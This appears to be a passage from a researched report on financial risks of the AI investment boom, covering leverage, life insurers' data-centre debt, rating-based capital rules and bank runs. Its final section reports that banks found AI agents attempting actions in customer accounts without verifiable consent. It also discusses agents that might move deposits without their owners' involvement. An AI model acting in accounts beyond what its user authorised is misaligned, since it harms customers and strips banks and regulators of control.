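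Investors who have borrowed can make a fall in prices worse. The Bank of Canada's *Financial markets* explains that heavy losses or margin calls can make them sell their holdings suddenly. A margin call is a lender's demand for more cash or collateral when the assets behind a loan lose value.

Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its investors' money and borrows $900 million to buy $1 billion of shares. Its assets are then ten times its capital. If the shares fall by 5 percent, they are worth $950 million. The fund still owes $900 million, leaving $50 million, half of its investors' money.

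Assets are now 19 times capital. If the fund's lenders insist on the original limit of ten, it can hold only $500 million of shares and has to sell $450 million, nearly half of what it has left. If these sales push the price down another 2 percent, the fund loses a further $10 million and must sell another $90 million. An initial fall of 10 percent would have wiped out its capital.

For a fund with capital *E* that wants to keep its leverage at *L*, a fall in prices of *f* leads to sales of:

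*L* × (*L* − 1) × *f* × *E*

Forced sales rise roughly with the square of *L*, so they grow much faster than leverage does. The table shows the effect of a 5 percent fall on funds that each start with $100 million of capital.

| Assets per dollar of capital | Shares held at the start | Capital lost | Forced sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (no borrowing) | $100 million | $5 million | None |
| $2 | $200 million | $10 million | $10 million |
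| $5 | $500 million | $25 million | $100 million |
| $10 | $1 billion | $50 million | $450 million |

Hedge fund leverage was the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, but the typical fund does not necessarily resemble the last row. The Fed's broadest measure divides a fund's total positions by its investors' money. Those positions include derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a bond. A fund that buys $5 billion of government bonds and bets against $5 billion of very similar ones has $10 billion of positions, but a general fall in bond prices would hardly affect it.

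Much of the record leverage supports trades of this kind. The Federal Reserve found in its May report that funds had cut back one popular trade, which exploits price gaps between government bonds and futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date). It also found that they had expanded similar trades involving interest rate swaps. Funds also used leverage to hold shares, but the Fed did not say how much of it supported AI shares.

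An AI slump could affect the bond trades indirectly. A fund that lost money on technology shares might sell government bonds to meet a margin call, or its lenders might demand more collateral for all its positions. Lending to hedge funds is concentrated in the larger ones, so trouble at one of them could force sales in several markets.

The Fed's comprehensive data on hedge funds arrive two quarters late, so they are out of date by the time it publishes them. The May edition used figures for the third quarter of 2025. On the same schedule, the November edition would cover early 2026, and hedge funds' borrowing may have risen or fallen since then.

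Broker-dealers could soften the fall by buying what the funds had to sell. Their leverage was near historic lows in May, which gave them room to buy, but the Fed judged their capacity adequate only for normal times. Dealers limit their estimated losses on the securities they hold, and these estimates rise when prices swing sharply. A dealer could therefore reach its limit without buying anything and have to turn sellers away.

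### Bond funds and business development companies

High-yield bond funds and business development companies both hold some of the riskier data-centre debt. The Fed reported that spreads on high-yield bonds, which come from borrowers rated below investment grade, had risen slightly since the spring. This suggests that lenders had become a little more wary of weaker companies, although the November figures cover companies in every industry.

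Most bond funds let investors withdraw on any business day, but some of their bonds may take much longer to sell at a fair price. Suppose investors with $30 million in a $100 million fund ask for their money back. If the fund can sell its bonds only at 5 percent below their recorded value, it must sell $31.6 million worth to pay them. The other investors' $70 million stake falls to $68.4 million. Each investor therefore has a reason to leave before the others, even if most of the bonds are sound.

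Forced sales also raise the cost of new borrowing. If a bond that pays $8 a year falls from $100 to $80, a buyer earns $8 a year on $80, or 10 percent. A developer selling a similar new bond would have to offer about 10 percent interest, and a project that was profitable at 8 percent might no longer be worth building.

Business development companies are less vulnerable to sudden withdrawals. Some trade on a stock exchange, so an investor who wants to leave sells shares to somebody else and the company keeps its loans. Others buy back a limited number of shares, often 5 percent a quarter. In November, the Fed reported that these companies' share prices had recently fallen, that some were still restricting withdrawals, and that investors were taking out more money than they put in. The restrictions prevent forced sales, but net withdrawals still leave a company with less to lend.

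These companies also borrow, and US law allows them up to two dollars of debt for each dollar of shareholders' money. At that limit, a 10 percent loss on a company's assets would reduce shareholders' money by 30 percent, and the company could not take on new debt until it was back within the limit. Small firms in other industries could then find it harder to get a loan because their lender had lost money on data centres.

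Private lenders get some of their money from banks. At the end of 2025, banks had committed $2.6 trillion in loans and credit lines to other financial firms, according to the Fed's May edition. About a quarter, or $650 billion, was for private equity, business development companies and private credit, up 17 percent in a year. These commitments may overlap with the $1 trillion AI exposure, which includes private credit vehicles, but most of the borrowers' investments have nothing to do with AI. Banks can usually claim repayment before the funds' own investors, so the investors would have to lose a great deal before the banks lost anything.

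### When nobody knows who has lost money

A simple example shows how the opacity that Barr warned about could cause more selling than the losses themselves would justify.

Suppose ten funds each manage $1 billion, and one has lost half its money on a failed data centre. If investors know which fund it is, they try to withdraw from that one. If they don't know, each fund has a one-in-ten chance of being the one with the loss, and an expected loss of 5 percent. Cautious investors might leave all ten. A loss of $500 million could then set off withdrawals from funds worth $10 billion, and healthy funds might have to sell good assets to repay investors.

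Opacity can also slow a sell-off for a while. Private loans rarely trade, so investors do not see daily price drops, and many owners could not sell quickly. This gives a borrower with a temporary problem time to recover. But if the problem is permanent, losses can build up until a default reveals them, and investors may then doubt the stated value of every similar loan. Barr's argument is strongest for funds that promise investors quick access to their money but own debt that few outsiders can value.

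Selling could speed up if traders act alike, and Barr also warned that AI models might lead them to do so. The ECB warned that debt makes the consequences harder to contain, because losses could spread beyond the stock market if investors' mood changed.

### How much growth depends on AI

Furman used FRB/US, a Fed forecasting model, to estimate how much the AI boom has added to the US economy. He compared the actual economy with a simulated one in which spending on data centres and computing equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

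Imports explain most of the difference. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians count a chip from Taiwan as US investment and then subtract the same amount as an import. Furman assumed that imports made up 75 percent of the extra spending overall, with a share of nearly 90 percent for computers and about 10 percent for construction. Trade data suggest that the overall share could be even higher, which would make the effect on GDP smaller.

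The rise in share prices roughly doubled the effect, because people tend to spend more when their investments have gained value. Together, the two booms raised GDP by about 0.6 percent, or about $200 billion a year, and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

If the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Growth of 2 percent, for example, would become about 1.5 percent in the first year. Furman described this result as "nothing resembling a recession", but stressed that it came from just one model.

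Other accounts give AI a larger role. The subtitle of Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* quotes the view that the US could "be in a recession" without data centres. The Board also called AI investment an important source of growth in 2026. Part of the disagreement may be about what to include in the calculation. Data-centre spending looks far more important to growth before subtracting imported equipment, and Furman's simulation also allows for other activity that AI has displaced.

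That displacement may be large. The boom came when the Fed considered the economy to be at full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates and discouraged other investment, such as housing. Private investment outside data centres and computing equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent in a year after adjusting for costs. If an AI slump brought interest rates down, some of this activity could slowly recover, though builders might still struggle to get loans.

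An AI slump would probably not take away large productivity gains, because these have yet to appear. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Fed staff, found that AI's effects on jobs and productivity so far appear small. Companies could also keep using AI tools after share prices fell.

Furman's estimate of 0.6 percent is the best available guide to the direct effects, but it could understate the harm from a financial crisis. In FRB/US, a fall in investment and share prices works roughly like a rise in reverse, only faster in this case. But lenders can force funds to sell when prices fall, which has no equivalent when prices rise. The simulation also starts with lower investment and share prices, not with failed funds or banks that refuse to lend.

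The potential loss will also grow if the build-out continues. In Furman's simulations, the build-out alone would raise GDP by about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028 if spending levelled off at the pace expected for the end of 2026. If spending kept growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect would reach about 0.7 percent. Total spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5 percent of GDP, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to average 3.6 percent from 2025 to 2032. A collapse in 2028 would therefore probably reduce growth more than one today, and there would be more debt to repay.

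## Why AI debt is reaching life insurers

The Board lists life insurers among the holders of riskier data-centre debt, along with high-yield bond funds and business development companies. Life insurers are by far the largest of the three, with $11.2 trillion of assets at the end of 2025 according to the Federal Reserve, and much of their money comes from people saving for retirement.

### How an insurer profits from an annuity

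An annuity is a contract in which a customer pays an insurer now, often in a lump sum, in return for a promised sum or income later. US retail annuity sales reached a record $461 billion in 2025, according to *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026), which draws on research by the rating agency Morningstar DBRS. One popular kind pays a fixed interest rate for several years, much like a long-term savings account. Another pays interest linked to a share index but protects the customer's original sum if the index falls.

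The insurer invests the money and keeps the difference between what it earns and what it has promised. Suppose it sells $1 billion of annuities that pay 4.5 percent a year and buys public bonds that yield 5.5 percent. It earns $55 million a year and owes customers $45 million. If commissions and other costs take $6 million, the profit is $4 million. Investments that yield 6.5 percent would raise the profit to $14 million.

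Insurers had more reason to seek that extra yield in 2025, when falling interest rates reduced what they earned on new investments but the cost of their promises to policyholders stayed high.

Life insurers also want long-term debt. An insurer that has promised 4.5 percent on an annuity for ten years but buys one-year bonds will lose money if rates drop to 3 percent next year. It avoids this risk by buying debt that pays out when the annuities fall due. Insurers also want highly rated debt, because regulators require them to hold less capital against safer debt.

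Data-centre debt often has long terms and an investment-grade rating. Debt that is hard to sell also tends to pay more than a comparable public bond. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, ICLE (2026), attributes most of the extra yield on private credit to this "illiquidity premium". An insurer can hold such debt because its payments are predictable, while someone who might need cash next month should not. The idea is old. Metropolitan Life, for example, helped finance the Empire State Building with a private loan of $27.5 million.

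Some of the largest deals are open only to large investors. Buyers of the unregistered bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus must own at least $100 million of securities, according to Bisnow's *Wall Street Is Funding The AI Build-Out With Bonds*. This rule keeps small savers from buying the bonds directly, but their insurers can buy them with the savers' money.

### How much insurers own

Neither Lichtenberg nor EconoTimes gives a figure for life insurers' share of the riskier debt. In October 2026, analysts at the British bank Barclays estimated that life insurers held about 15 percent of a different category, public data-centre credit, and up to 85 percent of some deals. These figures spread through reposts of the bank's research, so outsiders cannot easily check the method.

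Barclays is also exposed to AI debt itself. Claims Journal's *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026) reported that the bank wanted to buy default protection on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt. The insurers that sell such protection are usually not life insurers, so this is a separate way for AI losses to reach the insurance industry.

If Barclays' category is similar to the Board's $1.1 trillion of public advanced computing debt, life insurers own roughly $165 billion of it. The industry had capital and surplus of $538.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Rosanes. The industry as a whole could easily bear a 10 percent loss on the $165 billion, which would use up about 3 percent of its capital and surplus.

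But some insurers hold much more hard-to-sell debt than others. Research described in PYMNTS's *Insurers Are Buying Up Private Credit Debt* found these holdings "unusually concentrated" in ten insurers, and at some companies such debt made up more than half of the bonds and loans backing their policies. The $165 billion also leaves out private loans, and life insurers are among the largest private lenders.

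Estimates of their private lending differ widely:

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Meisenzahl and colleagues | $849 billion in 2024 | Private placements |
| Rosanes | $807 billion in 2025 | Private, illiquid bonds |
| Rodriguez | $1.2 trillion in 2026 | Private credit that regulators are targeting |
| ICLE | $289 billion to $1.8 trillion | Range of recent estimates |

The first estimate comes from Meisenzahl, Overpeck and Polacek (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They found that private placements had grown from $386 billion in 2014 and made up 14 percent of general account assets, the investments that back an insurer's guaranteed promises. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) is the source of the $1.2 trillion figure. The totals vary so much because insurers' annual statements have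 no separate category for private credit, as ICLE points out. Data centres account for an unknown part of each total.

The Fed's measure of leverage adds a general reason for caution. It covers the ten largest publicly traded life insurers:

leverage = (total assets − separate account assets) ÷ (capital − unrealised gains and losses)

Separate accounts hold investments whose gains and losses mostly belong to the customer. In May the Federal Reserve reported that the ratio was well into the top quarter of its historical range, and it was reportedly still historically high in November. It had also been in the top quarter a year earlier, so most of this year's data-centre borrowing came too late to explain it. The measure excludes insurers owned by their policyholders, some of which are very large. It also excludes unrealised losses, so a fall in the price of data-centre bonds would not affect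 it until an insurer recorded a loss.

### What a ratio of 105 percent means

Barclays singled out Athene, a large annuity seller owned by the investment firm Apollo. The bank estimated that Athene's digital infrastructure holdings equal 105 percent of its statutory surplus. That surplus, an insurer's assets minus its liabilities under regulatory accounting, is its cushion against losses.

A simplified insurer shows what the ratio means. It has $1.1 billion of assets and owes policyholders $1 billion, so its surplus is $100 million. Of its assets, $105 million is digital infrastructure. If it permanently loses 10 percent of those holdings, assets fall by $10.5 million and the surplus shrinks to $89.5 million. In general:

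share of surplus lost = (holdings ÷ surplus) × share of holdings lost

| Loss on the holdings | Surplus lost | Surplus left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $10.5 million | $89.5 million |
| 30 percent | $31.5 million | $68.5 million |
| 50 percent | $52.5 million | $47.5 million |

Even if half of the money were lost, this insurer could still pay everything it owed, provided its other investments held their value. But it would probably be in trouble with its regulator and might have to stop selling annuities.

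A ratio above 100 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any major type of investment is large relative to life insurers' surplus. The Chicago Fed figures imply that the industry's general accounts hold about $6.1 trillion, or 11 times its surplus. Private placements alone equal nearly 160 percent of the surplus. Athene's ratio is notable because so much of the money depends on one industry, whose projects could run into trouble at the same time.

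The estimate could also be too high or too low. "Digital infrastructure" may include fibre networks and phone towers, which have a longer record than AI data centres. Athene has insurance companies in both the US and Bermuda, and the ratio is too high if the surplus figure covers fewer of them than the holdings figure does. But loans to diversified funds could contain data-centre debt that the analysts did not count.

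In *Athene Holding Ltd* (2025), Moody's rated the financial strength of Athene's insurance companies A1, the fifth-highest of its 21 grades, with a stable outlook. The rating is evidence that the company is strong, but it dates from July 2025, before most of the recent borrowing.

### When the lender and the insurer share an owner

Apollo arranges private loans and also owns an insurer that needs such investments. The actuarial firm Milliman reports that Apollo put about $38 billion into infrastructure, digital platforms and computing capacity from 2022 to 2025. Milliman suggests that borrowers who might once have gone to a regional bank may now go to large asset managers with access to insurers' capital.

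Privately owned insurers' share of US life insurers' assets rose from 2.5 percent to nearly 20 percent in 14 years (Recamara, 2026, *Privately-owned insurers now hold nearly 20% of US life industry assets*). Companies backed by alternative asset managers, firms that specialise in private loans and similar investments, made more than 40 percent of index-linked annuity sales among the 20 largest sellers in 2025.

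An asset manager with an insurer in its group has a steady supply of money to lend, and the insurer gets loans that it could not easily find itself. But the manager earns fees on a loan whether or not the loan is good, so it may be tempted to sell the insurer loans that an unrelated buyer would reject. Rosanes cites an analysis that found loans to affiliated funds made up roughly a fifth of the investments at some of these insurers. Rosanes also cites a Fed staff note that described such partnerships as opaque structures that hide how much both sides have borrowed.

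The conflict is limited when a manager owns the insurer outright, because the manager loses its stake if the insurer fails. Apollo, for example, owns Athene, which is worth far more to it than the fees on one bad loan. The incentive to be careful is weaker when the manager has only a small stake or a contract to manage the insurer's money.

These groups also connect the holders of AI debt to one another. *Life Insurers' Role in the Intermediation Chain of Public and Private Credit* (2025), another Fed note, examines life insurers whose affiliated managers run business development companies and pools of corporate loans. One group could therefore lose money on the same borrower through both its insurer and its funds.

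Senator Elizabeth Warren asked state regulators in September how they were dealing with private equity's ownership of life insurers, according to *Sen. Warren probes private equity's bet on life insurers* (Berry, 2026). Eleven days later, *State regulators push back on Sen. Warren's insurance probe* (Berry, 2026) reported their reply.

### Ratings that set capital requirements

US states regulate insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The Financial Times reported in June that the NAIC is reviewing insurers' data-centre investments. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) says NAIC staff want to know whether tenants can pay, when they can leave, and whether builders have a record of delays and cost overruns. Many projects received investment-grade ratings while still under construction.

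The NAIC described this review as part of its ongoing work across many types of investment, so the review does not show that the NAIC has found bad ratings. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), the question is whether insurers fully understand the credit risk in these projects.

A bond's rating matters because it determines how much capital an insurer must hold against it. Under the NAIC's formula, a life insurer must hold about 1.5 percent of a bond's value as capital if the bond is rated BBB, and about 3 percent if it is rated BB+, before adjustments for tax and diversification. BB+ is two grades below BBB and just below investment grade. For a $1 billion loan, a rating of BBB instead of BB+ would reduce the requirement from about $30 million to about $15 million.

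Most ratings on data-centre projects are private. The agency gives them to the borrower and the investors, who must file them with the NAIC, but the public cannot see them. Private ratings may be accurate, but fewer people can challenge them, and a borrower can choose the agency that offers the best grade.

Since January the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three grades. This should catch extreme cases but not the example above, even though the error there halves the capital requirement.

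Insurers can also lower their capital requirements with rated feeder notes. If an insurer invests $100 million directly in a private credit fund, the formula may treat the stake like shares and require capital of, say, 30 percent, or $30 million. Instead, a feeder company can raise the $100 million by issuing $85 million of BBB-rated notes and $15 million of equity, then invest it in the fund. An insurer that bought all the notes and equity would own the same loans but need only about $5.8 million of capital, with about $1.3 million for the notes and $4.5 million for the equity.

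The arrangement makes more sense if an outside investor buys the equity, because that investor takes the first $15 million of losses, which makes the notes safer than the fund. Moody's warned that these structures, though they use capital efficiently, carry untested credit risk, according to *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026). Muroff, an analyst at the research firm Octus, complains more broadly that the NAIC's formula treats this kind of leverage more favourably than the alternatives.

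Regulators have begun to respond. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* that nearly half of the life industry's bonds are privately placed and that the NAIC is changing how it classifies and discloses investment risk. In September, the NAIC proposed further checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance, according to Rodriguez.

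### Annuities that move to Bermuda

A reinsurer insures other insurers. It takes over some of an insurer's promises to customers in return for a payment, so that insurer needs less capital. Retirement Income Journal's *How Leveraged Are Bermuda Triangle Life Insurers?* describes how insurers led by asset managers use a reinsurer in the same group, often in Bermuda, to reduce the capital that new annuities and riskier investments require.

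Suppose $1 billion of annuities requires $80 million of capital in the US and $50 million under the reinsurer's rules. Moving them to the reinsurer frees $30 million, which the group can use to sell more annuities. The group still owes customers the same amount but holds less capital against it. If the reinsurer fails, the original insurer still has to pay its customers.

Insurers can defend the practice on the grounds that US regulators recognise Bermuda's supervision as adequate, that its rules may just measure some risks differently, and that reinsurers often have to set aside collateral. But it is harder for outsiders to see what backs the promises. Bermuda has a market in sidecars, which are reinsurance vehicles that let outside investors put up capital and share the profits and losses. *Private credit backs your clients' annuities, but disclosure is thin* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that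 this market has quadrupled since 2021 and that most sidecars do not disclose which assets back their liabilities. By July, the growth of private capital in life insurance had already prompted new disclosure rules in Bermuda, according to Recamara.

State regulators have also called for cash-flow testing, in which an insurer projects whether its investments would produce enough money to pay customers under poor conditions. Andersen, a regulator quoted in National Mortgage News' *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*, said that nearly all the companies had done robust tests, though information from more companies would have helped. This is some of the better evidence that insurers could pay, but its value depends on the tests' assumptions. A test that assumes a data centre's investment-grade rating is accurate will project few losses.

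### Who would pay if an insurer failed

Critics fear that the public would end up paying. In *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, Dayen (2026) argues that private equity firms use their life insurers as "dumping grounds for bad loans" and that state guaranty funds would then cover the insurers' liabilities.

A data centre's owners and any guarantor would take losses before its lenders did. An insurer's losses on the debt would then come out of its surplus, at its shareholders' expense. If the surplus ran out, state regulators would take over the company and use its remaining assets to pay customers. Guaranty funds would have to pay only if those assets fell short.

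Every state has a fund, but coverage for annuities is also limited, usually to $250,000 per customer at each failed insurer. A customer with a $200,000 annuity would be fully protected. If the insurer's assets covered 90 percent of what it owed, a customer with a $400,000 annuity would have the first $250,000 protected and recover 90 percent of the other $150,000, losing $15,000. Customers might also have to wait for access to their money.

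Dayen is right that an insurer's owners could keep the profits in good years and leave others to cover part of the losses if it fails. Most of that money would come from other insurers, because the funds generally collect from them after a failure. In many states they can deduct some of what they pay from their taxes, so taxpayers would pay a share over several years. The system works best when one badly run company fails. If AI losses hit many insurers at once, the healthy ones would have to pay for their failed rivals while their own surplus was shrinking.

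### Whether insurers can afford to wait

Insurers' main defence is that they hold debt until the borrower repays it, so falls in its market price do not matter. Regulatory accounting rules largely reflect this reasoning. They record most bonds at cost, with gradual adjustments, so a temporary 10 percent price drop would leave the surplus of the simplified insurer above at $100 million.

This protects an insurer from a panic, but not from downgrades or a borrower that never repays. If agencies cut the rating on the insurer's $105 million of digital infrastructure from BBB to BB, the capital charge would rise from about 1.5 to 4.5 percent. An insurer that aims to hold four times the required amount would need about $12.6 million more capital, before adjustments. That is more than the $10.5 million it lost in the earlier example, even though every borrower would still be paying.

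A downgrade of the insurer itself could be worse. PwC's *Implications of private asset volatility for US life insurers* (2026) describes companies that are short of capital while their sales fall, because distributors may stop selling a weaker insurer's products.

Insurers also argue that customers rarely withdraw suddenly, which is mostly true. An annuity owner who leaves early typically pays a charge, perhaps $7,000 on a $100,000 contract, and may owe tax. But charges do not always stop people. Executive Life, which had invested heavily in high-yield bonds, failed in 1991 after customers withdrew billions of dollars.

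Professional investors can withdraw their money faster. General American Life had sold them about $6.8 billion of funding agreements, contracts similar to annuities, that they could cash in at seven days' notice. After Moody's downgraded the company in 1999, they asked for more cash than it could raise, and state regulators stepped in within two weeks.

Life insurers now get some of their institutional money from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which Congress created in 1932 to support housing finance. S&P Global (2026) reported that insurers had borrowed $167.8 billion from these banks in 2025, mostly to invest at a higher return. The Royal Gazette (2026) reported that Athene was the second-largest borrower among the system's 6,486 members. The loans equal only about 3 percent of general account assets, so they are a much smaller threat to insurers than deposits are to a bank. But the Home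 Loan Banks require collateral, which an insurer then cannot sell to pay its customers. Morningstar DBRS warned that heavier reliance on these loans could leave insurers less flexibility in a crisis.

An insurer that needed cash might struggle to sell data-centre debt. When life insurers own 85 percent of a deal, the natural buyers are other life insurers, who would probably be worried about the same borrower.

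The remaining argument is that the tenants are strong. This is persuasive for a campus that Meta rents and guarantees, since Meta could pay out of its advertising income. It does not cover smaller AI companies without a guarantor, or buildings that developers fail to finish. Even a strong tenant can leave when its lease allows, and the insurer may then depend on a guarantee. National Mortgage News quotes the rating agency Fitch as calling life insurers' exposure to software companies almost negligible, but that is a poor guide to their exposure to data centres.

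## Barr's warning that AI agents could speed up bank runs

Barr argued in Milan that AI agents could make a bank run out of cash in minutes. Most bank customers can withdraw their money at any time without a fee. If too many do so at once, even a bank with sound loans can run out of cash, because borrowers repay those loans over many years.

### Why it can pay to leave first

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In a version with invented numbers, a hundred people each have $1 to invest. The investment pays $2 after two years, but only $1 if they cash it in after one. About 20 of them will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

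A bank can offer all of them some protection by promising $1.25 to anyone who withdraws after one year and about $1.88 to anyone who waits two. If 20 people withdraw after one year, the bank pays them $25 and keeps $75 invested, which grows to $150 for the other 80 to share.

But the bank has promised more than it could pay if everyone left early. After one year it has only $100, enough to pay 80 people. If *w* people leave, each person who waits gets:

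2 × (100 − 1.25*w*) / (100 − *w*)

| People who leave early | Each of them gets | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.25 | $1.88 |
| 40 | $1.25 | $1.67 |
| 60 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 70 | $1.25 | $0.83 |
| 80 | $1.25 | Nothing |

A depositor who doesn't need the money should wait if fewer than 60 people will withdraw, and should withdraw if more than 60 will. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects calm, only the 20 who need their money withdraw, and the bank is fine. If everyone expects a run, they all withdraw and the bank fails, even though nothing has gone wrong with its investments.

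Real runs usually start with bad news about a particular bank. The model explains why withdrawals can then far exceed what the news justifies.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The March 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, the fastest large run in US history up to that time, happened without AI agents. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, because companies kept far more in their accounts than the $250,000 that federal insurance covers for each depositor at each bank.

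On Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise new capital. Investors advised start-ups to get their money out. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed the bank that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion in deposits over ten days before it failed in 2008.

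Silicon Valley Bank owned securities that it could have borrowed against, but it struggled to move them to the Fed in time. Barr, then vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's review of the bank's failure.

The run was fast partly because the bank's customers knew one another, could move money from a phone and had a lot to lose. Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner traced payments between banks in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024) and found that large depositors drove runs on 22 banks that month. Twenty of the banks survived, mostly by borrowing.

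### What banks have seen and what Barr considers possible

Barr argued that AI agents could take over work that bank customers used to do themselves. In 2023, a start-up's finance director had to hear the news, decide what to do and send the money. An agent could constantly watch interest rates and signs of trouble at a bank, and move the deposit without waiting for its owner. Barr said this could produce "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks' usual ways of managing cash to work or for regulators to step in. WCBM's *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

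The argument also depends on many agents moving money at about the same time. If each one reacted to a different signal, withdrawals would be spread out and the bank could borrow to cover them as they came in. Barr discussed similar models mainly in connection with trading, but the same reasoning could apply to deposits if millions of customers relied on a few assistants.

Barr said all of this "may" happen. The only part Barr reported as already happening was that major banks had found agents trying to take actions in retail customers' accounts, and could not verify "authenticity, consent, and alignment with customer instructions". Barr did not name the banks, say how often this had happened or describe any money leaving.

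Some news reports made the finding sound worse. 信報財經新聞 said the agents had attempted unauthorised actions, and WCBM said in its headline that they were getting into accounts without permission. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) is closer to Barr's wording, saying the agents had no verifiable authorisation. Many of them may have been doing what the customer asked, but the bank can't tell these agents from a malfunctioning one or a thief's.

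Banks had described such attempts before the speech. In October, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reported that banks were rewriting their terms of service to ban agents such as Muse, a personal assistant from Meta. The broker Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

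This is good evidence that customers have begun to use agents for banking, but it is little evidence about runs, because nobody has reported agents withdrawing money from a bank in trouble. It also concerns retail accounts, most of which are small enough to be fully insured. The large depositors who drove the 2023 runs were mainly companies and other institutions, so agents that manage corporate cash would matter more for Barr's scenario than household assistants.

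### A run over two days and over thirty minutes

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits, half of them uninsured, and depositors decide to withdraw $40 billion of the uninsured money. The bank has $12 billion in cash and can immediately borrow $15 billion from the Fed against collateral it has already pledged there. It could borrow a further $20 billion against other securities it owns, but arranging this would take until the next morning.

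In total, the bank can raise $47 billion, more than enough to pay everyone who wants to leave. Its survival depends on how fast they withdraw their money. The table is based on an assumed ten-hour banking day and steady withdrawals.

| Length of the run | Withdrawals | When the first $27 billion runs out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | $2 billion an hour | It lasts until the extra $20 billion arrives | The bank pays everyone |
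| One day | $4 billion an hour | After 6 hours 45 minutes | The bank runs out of cash |
| Thirty minutes | $1.3 billion a minute | After about 20 minutes | The bank runs out of cash |

The bank survives only if, at every moment *t*, the withdrawals so far are no larger than the money it has been able to raise:

withdrawals(*t*) ≤ cash + borrowing(*t*)

This bank would already fail in a one-day run, which customers with phones can cause without agents, so agents would make little difference to the outcome. They matter more for a bank that is fairly well prepared. If the bank could arrange the extra $20 billion in three hours instead of overnight, it would survive the one-day run but not the thirty-minute one.

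A bank can also prepare well enough that the speed of a run doesn't matter. If the bank in the example arranged another $13 billion of borrowing in advance, it could pay out the whole $40 billion however quickly depositors withdrew it. In 2024 Barr suggested requiring larger banks to hold cash and pledged collateral in proportion to their uninsured deposits, which would prepare them in this way.

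A bank can send only the money it has, so $40 billion would not actually leave in half an hour. The remaining requests would wait in a queue, as requests for $100 billion did at Silicon Valley Bank. But the authorities would have minutes to decide whether to lend to the bank or close it. In 2023 they had a night before they closed Silicon Valley Bank, and then a weekend to decide what to do about its depositors.

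### How AI agents behaved in a simulated run

There is some experimental evidence on whether agents would act alike. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play investors in a mutual fund, each deciding independently whether to cash in its shares. The payoffs resembled those in the Diamond–Dybvig model. A strong fund could survive even if everyone left, a weak one would fail whatever the investors did, and a fund in between would survive only if enough of them stayed.

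The researchers tested two kinds of AI. Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, all withdrew their money, even when the fund was strong. Staying invested sometimes paid nothing, while leaving paid a small, guaranteed amount. Each time staying paid nothing, a program lowered its estimate of what staying was worth and became less likely to try it again, so it had little chance to learn that staying was usually better.

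Large language models, which reason from the information in their instructions, never cashed in when the fund was strong. In the middle range, some left and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. They had predicted different behavior from the other investors. The theory allows both a run and no run in this range, and nothing in the instructions indicated which was more likely.

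Personal assistants such as Muse are built on language models, so the second result is more relevant. It counts against the simplest version of Barr's fear, in which copies of one model all withdraw money at the first sign of trouble. But even if only some depositors withdraw, the others can lose money, as happens in the Diamond–Dybvig example when 70 people leave and 30 wait.

In a further, less reassuring test, the researchers gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. The models' beliefs became more similar, and they took the same action. Real agents would also get information from many places, which might make them act more alike. Depending on the news, they could all stay or all leave.

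The experiment used a stylised fund, though Anand and colleagues say the framework also applies to bank runs. A real customer's agent would behave differently if the customer had told it to put safety first. It might empty an account on weak evidence, since moving the money costs almost nothing.

### Higher costs without a panic

Agents could also hurt banks slowly, by moving deposits to whichever accounts pay the most interest. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, described this danger in September, seven weeks before Barr spoke. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* points out that checking accounts pay 0.1 percent on average, while an assistant could soon move spare cash automatically into accounts paying 3.3 to 5.0 percent. The Chinese financial site JRJ quoted Slok as worrying that banks would lose the cheap deposits they rely on to make loans.

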